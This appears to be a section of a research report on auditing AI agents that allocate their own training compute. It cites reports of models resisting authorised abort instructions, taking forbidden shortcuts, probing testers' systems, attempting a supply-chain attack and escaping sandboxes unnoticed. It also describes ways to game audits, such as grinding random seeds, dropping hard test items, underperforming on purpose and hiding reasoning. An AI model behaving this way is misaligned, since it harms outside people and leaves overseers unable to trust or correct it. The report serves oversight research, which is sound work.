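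Qu and colleagues report only one run per setting, and the mathematics test has 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is a single problem. They also didn't test the second arrangement, because their system accepted any new version that ran properly. The results are too limited to rank the three arrangements, and they give no reason yet to let an agent set its own weights.

### Would an agent favour general capabilities anyway?

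An agent that sets its own weights might lean towards capabilities nobody asked for. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some goals are useful steps towards almost any other goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists resources, information and cognitive self-enhancement among the proposed examples. On this view, a writing agent and a code-repair agent would both have a reason to get better at planning, or at persuading people to give them a larger budget. They would also have a reason to stop people from changing their weights, because an agent with new weights would no longer pursue its old objective.

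An agent can be planning well when it puts more effort into skills that make others easier to learn, since those skills are worth more. This becomes a problem when the agent builds abilities its owner would not have wanted.

Critics doubt that the tendency is strong. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that random desires would only bias an agent towards such choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of the convergence argument, concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from an incentive of unknown size. Limited practice time weakens the argument further, because an agent with little of it left has little reason to work on general capabilities whose benefits come late.

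Recent tests suggest that models seldom seek power unprompted. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer for a total of 2,800 maintenance tasks. They looked for actions beyond what the task required, such as collecting resources, adding access rights or hiding what the model had done. An automated judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but it often started the next task on the list before anyone told it to, so some of its cases look more like confusion than power-seeking.

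When the researchers sent Claude Opus 4.6 an authorised instruction to abandon a task, it rejected the instruction 60% to 70% of the time, usually because it took the message for a trick. The suspicion was understandable, since the instruction arrived as an ordinary user message. But an owner who wants to change an agent's weights midway needs a channel that the agent trusts.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on tasks with an official route and a shortcut that was usually against the rules, such as taking another team's cloud credits. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Blocking the official route raised shortcut use from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210, while telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. In a follow-up with two Gemini models and a blocked route, the models took the shortcut in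 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem. That is encouraging for letting agents propose changes, although a simple reminder of the rules worked just as well.

Neither study let the models choose what to train on. Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents came closer to making that choice, since they built memory and performance-tracking tools that nobody had requested. Those tools helped with the assigned tasks, so they are evidence that agents acquire useful general abilities without being asked, but not that they do so against their owners' wishes.

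### When improvement makes an agent less safe

There is stronger evidence for a less dramatic problem, in which self-improving agents lose safe habits that their objective leaves out. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied four kinds of self-improvement: training the weights, accumulating memories, making tools and rearranging the workflow (the steps the agent follows).

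In a test of memory, an agent built on a 480-billion-parameter coding model solved software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that worked. Before this, it had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful programs. With the new strategies in its prompt, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced the harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals only to 66.9%.

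Changing the workflow had a similar effect. A different agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after 20 rounds of optimising its workflow for programming tests. The new workflow made three attempts and combined them, which tended to favour the most detailed answer even when the request was harmful. Models trained by Absolute Zero's self-play also became less safe, although the tasks they invented contained nothing openly harmful. Agents made or used tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases, but without an earlier version to compare, this result shows a risk and can't establish that safety declined.

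Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories of only harmless tasks, and all seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests on all three tests. On a web-browsing test, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Lengthening the prompt by the same amount without adding memories had little effect. The researchers conclude that an agent learns how to proceed from memories of completed tasks, but not when to refrain.

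Two other follow-ups measured usefulness and safety together. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools. They completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for unchanged copies. Across all the task versions the researchers tried, the self-revising assistants behaved unsafely in 32% of attempts, compared with 24% for the copies. The researchers kept revising the tasks to find ones where only the changed assistant failed, so this safety gap is probably smaller in ordinary use.

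In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful tasks into the practice of 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 saved unsafe routines, and 15 repeated the harm in a new session where every request was harmless. On one agent, checking routines both when the agent saved them and when it reused them reduced this later harm from 21.3% to 4.0%.

In most of these experiments, the agents learned from success at their tasks and got no reward for declining harmful requests. In *SIGMA*, Gatys and Cheng (2026) instead treated safe behaviour as a skill to practise. Their model invents ethical dilemmas from a written specification of how it should behave, answers them and grades its own answers. Its harmfulness score on one test of agents fell from 22.6 to 14.8, and its score for misaligned behaviour on another fell from 79.1 to 3.8. Self-improvement can therefore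 make an agent safer if safety is among the capabilities it works to improve, but someone still has to write the specification.

### Ceilings and prior approval

For a dangerous capability, a weight may not be enough. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, warns that self-evolving agents may acquire abilities beyond those they were designed to have. Suppose each block of code repair adds 5 points to code repair and 4 points to the agent's ability to break into other people's systems. The owner could give breaking in a negative weight of −0.5. But if code repair has a weight of 0.6, the block is still worth 3 − 2 = 1 point, so the agent carries on. A ceiling does not allow this trade. It requires

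$$c_j \le u_j$$

at all times, where $c_j$ is the agent's competence on the restricted skill and $u_j$ is the highest level the owner permits.

Banning practice on the restricted skill would not enforce the ceiling, because practising related skills also improves it. If the restricted skill starts at 20% and the ceiling is 40%, the agent reaches the ceiling after five blocks of code repair without ever practising an attack. Someone therefore has to test the restricted skill directly and pause the related practice before the skill passes the ceiling.

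Prior approval suits capabilities whose value depends on who uses them. A security team, for instance, may want an agent that finds weaknesses in the team's own systems. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) applies prior approval to robots and discusses what a robot may change about itself and what evidence it should provide first. It notes that a simulated safety check is only as reliable as the robot's model of its own body, which can go out of date.

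Approvals can go out of date too, so an approval should lapse when the conditions behind it change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, used language models to make permission-checking programs more efficient, then changed how the permissions worked. Systems that relied on old test scores kept running unsafe programs in 22 of 48 cases, even though each of those systems had a correct program in its archive. When the systems used fresh scores, none of the 48 cases failed the original tests, but three were unsafe on new ones.

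### Skills that a success rate misses

Weights and ceilings work only for qualities that somebody measures. Calibration, or how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy, doesn't show up in a success rate. The five-skill agent solves 64% of its mathematics problems whether or not it can tell which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to a user, a wrong one −2, and "I don't know" 0. Over 100 problems, an agent that always answers scores 64 − 72 = −8. If it learns to say "I don't know" in place of half its wrong answers, it scores 64 − 36 = 28. Its success rate is still 64%, so an agent following a rule based on success rates would find no progress and stop the practice that produced the improvement.

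Asking for clarification does have its own test in the running case, but the test includes only requests where the agent should ask. An agent that questioned every request would therefore score 100%, even though it would be tiresome to use. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with refusals. Adding memories of refused requests made agents safer, but it also made them refuse harmless requests.

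A better test would include clear requests as well as ambiguous ones. If the agent asks about 27% of the ambiguous requests and 5% of the clear ones, its score could be the difference, 22 points. An agent that always asks and an agent that never asks would then both score zero.

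## How can people audit the agent's choices?

Weights and ceilings constrain an agent only if someone can check that it keeps to them. An audit should establish how many hours of computing the agent used, which skills it practised and why, what the practice changed, and whether the agent stayed within its limits. This takes several kinds of evidence, because a meter can record that the agent used 950 hours but not whether it used them well, and test scores can rise even if the agent didn't spend the hours as it declared.

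The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. How an agent divides its practice should be easier to monitor than most of its behaviour, because each choice happens at a known time and uses a measurable number of computing hours.

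### What the record should contain

In the second month of the running example, a bandit rule picked asking for clarification for the first 50-hour block. A useful record of that decision would look roughly like this:

| Entry | Example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate skills | The five skills, plus reading scanned tables, which the agent proposed and the owner has not yet approved | Allocation program |
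| Estimates at the time | Average gain per block: mathematics 0.5, code repair 1.6, web research 0.8, writing 0, clarification 3.2 | Test program |
| Rule | Softmax with a bonus for neglected skills, its settings, and the current weights and ceilings | Allocation program |
| Random seed | The seed, and the number it produced for this block: 0.62 | Owner |
| Compute | 50 hours planned, 49 used, and on how many chips | Computing cluster |
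| Change in competence | Clarification up 1 point, with the number of test attempts | Test program |
| Human decisions | None | Owner |
| Reason | The agent's own explanation, if it gave one | Agent |

The estimates have to be recorded before the block starts, or someone could adjust them afterwards to fit whatever the agent practised. The record should also include the skills the agent passed over, because an entry with only "practised clarification" doesn't show how close writing came to being picked. The owner should also keep copies of the agent from before and after each block so that an auditor can retest them later.

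The entry for human decisions affects who gets the credit. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Anyone who read only its output would have credited the program with some of the user's choices. Liu and van der Schaar sensibly suggest asking who made the decisions while the agent was learning, regardless of who wrote the original program.

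The agent should write its explanation and no other part of the record. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that anyone who treats an AI system as a potential adversary should distrust its reasoning and other outputs, and should protect the systems that record and display them as security-critical. Rein thinks current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, because recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but an incident that left no evidence would be missing from the sample.

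Keeping the agent away from its own records is hard. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that tested those same models. AISI describes a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but an agent trying to raise its score may well try to access the program that records it.

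### Checking the hours and the rule

The auditor can start by adding up the metered compute for each skill and comparing it with the shares the agent declared. A skill's share of hours can differ from its share of compute. Suppose the agent declares 665 hours of code repair and 285 hours of everything else, so code repair is 70% of the total. If the code repair jobs ran on two chips and the other jobs on one, code repair used 82% of the compute. Small gaps usually have ordinary causes, such as crashed jobs that were restarted, so the owner can set a tolerance of a few per cent.

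The auditor has to read the training problems in a random sample of jobs to find out what the agent practised. A meter doesn't show this, because a job labelled "code repair" may contain any kind of problem.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on this measure. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the training algorithms and datasets.

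Next, the auditor can rerun the rule. For the block in the table above, the rule gave clarification a 71% chance. The five chances are laid end to end between 0 and 1, with clarification last, so any random number above about 0.29 selects clarification. The number was 0.62, so the rule selected clarification. If the agent had practised code repair instead, it would have departed from its rule. A computer can rerun a month of such decisions in moments.

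Random choice leaves a loophole if the agent can pick its own seed. Suppose the rule gives code repair a 50% chance of every block. Code repair will then get at least 14 of a month's 20 blocks about 6% of the time. An agent that wanted that result could try seeds until one produced it, which would take about 17 tries on average, and the replay would not reveal this. The owner should therefore draw the seed after the estimates are in the record.

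Replaying also leaves the estimates unchecked. If the test program overstated the gain in clarification, the agent will have applied the rule correctly to a wrong number. The auditor can check for this by retesting a few of the saved copies on fresh problems, which requires far fewer resources than repeating the training.

### Checking the results

The auditor also has to test skills the agent did not practise, because training may have changed them too. This matters most for a skill with a ceiling. In the earlier example, five blocks of code repair raised the agent's ability to break into other people's systems to its ceiling. If the agent practises code repair for 14 blocks in a month, a test at the end of the month comes nine blocks too late, so the auditor has to test during the month.

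A low score doesn't prove that an ability is missing. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could run a short round of training to bring out abilities a developer has hidden. The same method would help auditors check ceilings on restricted skills. If an hour of practice takes a copy of the agent from 30% to 60% on a restricted skill, the agent was much closer to dangerous than its score suggested. The auditor would have to delete the copy after the test.

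To judge whether the agent chose well, the auditor needs something to compare it with. The simplest comparison is a second copy that starts from the same point and divides the same hours evenly. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Skill | Gain with the agent's division | Gain with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 2 |
| Code repair | 9 | 4 |
| Web research | 1 | 2 |
| Writing | 0 | 1 |
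| Clarification | 1 | 3 |

If all skills are weighted equally, the agent's division and the even split are each worth 12 points. If the owner weights the skills by users' requests, as in the previous section, the agent's division is worth 4.9 points and the even split 2.9. But with 800 test attempts per skill, the standard error of that 2-point lead is about 1.4 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Averaging six such comparisons would reduce the error to about 0.6, making a lead that stayed at 2 points clear. Each comparison takes another 950 hours, and an owner who ran two a year would need three years to finish six.

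An even split of effort is a low standard, so an agent that repeatedly does worse than it should explain why. The agent may have a good reason, such as working on a skill whose benefits come late. In that case, the record should state when the agent expects the gains, so the auditor can check then. Ren and colleagues mention a stricter version of this idea from the 1990s, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which undid a learner's earlier changes to itself unless the learner's long-term rewards had sped up.

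### When the agent explains itself in words

A language model that divides its own time may not use a formula that an auditor can rerun. But it will usually give a reason, such as "I will practise writing because its score fell by 6 points". The auditor can check whether the score fell and whether the model spent more hours on writing.

To find out whether the drop was really the reason, the auditor has to restore the saved copy, give it the same record without the drop in the writing score, and ask it to decide again. Because models answer differently from one run to the next, the auditor needs to repeat the test many times. If the agent picks writing in 30 of 40 runs with the drop and in 28 of 40 without it, the drop probably made little difference. If it picks writing in only 5 of the 40 runs without the drop, the reason is believable.

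The evidence on how far to trust such explanations is mixed, and it comes from other kinds of decision. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack during a hacking test at AISI. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, and this one targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test.

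When the researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. An auditor who read only the model's reasoning might have accepted that it had made an honest mistake.

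Other results differ from one model to the next. In its sabotage tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to do this. A good result for one version of an agent is therefore little evidence about the next version, and a self-improving agent keeps producing new versions.

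Auditors can also read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. This working is becoming less informative because models need it less. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Dividing 950 hours among five skills is much easier, so a model like this could probably do the whole calculation without writing any of it down.

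In another of these tests, researchers told models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the instructions were explicit, the test doesn't measure how often models leave things out on their own. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

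Auditors can learn more from a model by asking it questions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that monitors did better when researchers asked a model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies. An auditor could ask the five-skill agent what result would have changed its decision, then add that result to the record, rerun the decision, and see whether the agent chooses differently. If the agent's answer doesn't match how it allocates its hours, the allocation is better evidence.

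### An agent that spent 70% of its time on one skill

Suppose that in a later month the agent divides its practice into 20 blocks of 47.5 hours. It gives 14 blocks (70%) to code repair, two blocks (10%) each to mathematics and web research, and one block (5%) each to writing and clarification.

An auditor can summarise how concentrated this is with the entropy of the shares $p_i$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 0.25 + 0.23 + 0.23 + 0.15 + 0.15 \approx 1.01.$$

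Raising $e$ to this power gives the effective number of skills, $e^{1.01} \approx 2.7$, which means the agent's practice is about as concentrated as an even split among 2.7 skills. The number would be 5 if the agent had split the month evenly among all five skills, and 1 if it had spent the whole month on one.

The auditor should investigate a large drop in the number, such as from 4.6 to 2.7 in three months. But 2.7 isn't bad in itself, and the auditor should rule out several innocent explanations before suspecting lock-in.

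An auditor first checks the weights. In the earlier example, when the owner weighted the skills by users' requests, the rule gave code repair 648 of 950 hours, or 68%. If those weights are still in force, the agent may have done almost exactly what the owner asked. In that case, the auditor next asks the owner whether half of all requests still involve code repair.

The difference in hours may also come from how long each attempt takes. At six minutes per attempt, 665 hours of code repair is 6,650 attempts. At 45 seconds per attempt, 95 hours of mathematics is 7,600, so the agent made more attempts at mathematics than at code repair.

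Chance is another possibility, which the owner can confirm or rule out with the replay if they chose the seed. The agent may also be rotating its focus among skills. If it has five skills, concentrates on a different one each month, and rotates the smaller shares in the same way, every skill will have had 20% of the time after five months, and the effective number for the whole period will be 5. So it makes sense to calculate the number both for a single month and for a longer period.

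Finally, code repair may be helping the other skills. If so, their scores should have risen too much for one or two blocks of practice to explain. If the scores have fallen instead, and the weights don't justify the loss, the auditor can ask for the test described earlier, in which a copy of the agent practises a neglected skill for a fixed time.

The effective number can hide problems as well as raise false alarms. It would still be 2.7 if the agent had spent 70% of its time on writing, regardless of what users needed. Like the effect of equal weights, it also depends on how someone draws up the list. If the same 665 hours were divided evenly among the three code repair entries on the earlier list, the number would rise to 5.9 out of seven. An auditor should therefore compare the number only between months that use the same list.

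### What an audit can miss

An audit is weak if the agent runs its own tests. Suppose the agent solves 50% of its test problems and none of the hardest fifth. If it drops that fifth from the test, its score rises to 62.5%, although its abilities haven't changed. It might do this in good faith because it believes the problems are faulty. Someone else should hold the test problems and decide which ones to remove.

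Nobody can test for every skill that training might build. If practice in code repair also improves a skill that auditors don't test for, the hours will match, the replay will work and all the test results will look normal. Auditors can reduce this risk by testing the agent on a wide range of randomly chosen tasks, but they can't remove it. The tests they do have may also stop being informative. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

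The number of decisions also makes auditing difficult. People can read 20 decisions about blocks, but the agent also chooses individual problems. At six minutes per attempt and eight attempts per problem, 950 hours is enough for about 1,190 problems. A person who spent two minutes on each choice would need about 40 hours to review one month of one agent's choices.

Sampling helps if failures are common. If 1% of decisions break the rules, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one decision in 10,000 matters, the same sample has a 3% chance of including one. It would be better to have a computer replay every decision and have people read a random sample, plus every decision that reaches a ceiling or changes the rule.

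Automated monitors will probably do the rest of the reading, and they miss things too. In the AISI tests that 凤凰网 reports, models tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

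Even a prompt alarm may not stop a process quickly. Rein links to an OpenAI report about an agent that found a way to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. That would be soon enough for a 50-hour block of practice, but might not be if the agent was about to copy a bad routine into a shared library.

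Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this does not necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own figures, which are based on reading the model's internal states. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little evidence of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

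An audit of how the agent used its hours is harder to game than a test of its skills. The audit covers work already done, so the agent can't behave better for it unless it knew in advance which month the auditor would choose. But an agent that recognised a test of a restricted skill could fail on purpose and appear to be safely below its ceiling. A model might also influence its own training in ways that leave all of these records looking normal.

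AISI's May 2026 report drew on interviews with 25 experts and found more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work for today's systems. The experts disagreed about whether watching a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm. The summary warns that some losses of oversight could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks the properties it depends on.

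### What companies and regulators check in 2026

Companies have begun to publish figures about AI's part in its own development, but most measure how much work AI does. Few show which capabilities that work is meant to improve.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), for example, describes an October 2026 report from Google DeepMind. According to the article, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. An auditor could learn from the report how often people were involved, but not whether the effort went into mathematics or writing.

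The company's later statements instead emphasize recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. In an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu called it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) goes further, reporting that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models. Radar Digital is a small news site, and its claim needs confirmation. If it is true, agents at a leading company already make the kind of choices an allocation audit would cover.

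*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published in December, discusses a measure for deciding when to slow down. It includes the company's record of pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A month earlier, OpenAI had published its own figures and proposed that companies agree not to pass certain limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but notes that it does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning.

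That makes pretraining loss nearly useless for auditing the five-skill agent, which does most of its practice in the second stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An agent could therefore change its priorities completely without affecting this measure. Lorica adds that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning.

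Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, comes closer. It covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company allocates its compute. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the first measure is meant to detect a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that leads, for example by choosing the direction of research, which is an allocation choice on a very large scale.

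The compute measure can show where a developer is concentrating its effort and how that changes. Anthropic also calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Such figures would show an agent's choices only if they were broken down by capability and separated the compute the agent assigned from the compute people assigned. Outsiders can't supply that breakdown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute each of five leading developers uses, but its totals combine research, training and serving users.

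Someone inside the company could see more. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation, which include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through these principles one by one. Evaluators with that access could ask for the allocation log, if the company keeps one.

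Even an auditor with broad access may be unable to publish the evidence. METR had unusually broad access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. A detailed record of which skills a company's agents are practising would probably be just as sensitive, so the public might see an auditor's verdict but little of the evidence.

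The European Union's AI Act provides the strongest legal powers among the measures described here. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, sets out what the accompanying Code of Practice expects of developers' evaluations. Self-improvement is among the matters it lists. Evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, reduce the risk that a model underperforms on purpose, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

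These requirements make it easier to check the results of an agent's choices than the choices themselves. An evaluation might show that a model has become dangerously good at hacking or at improving itself. The model could have gained those skills because people asked for them, because its rule favoured them, or because they came with practice in code repair. The evaluator could find out which only if the developer had kept the hours, estimates and seed for each block.
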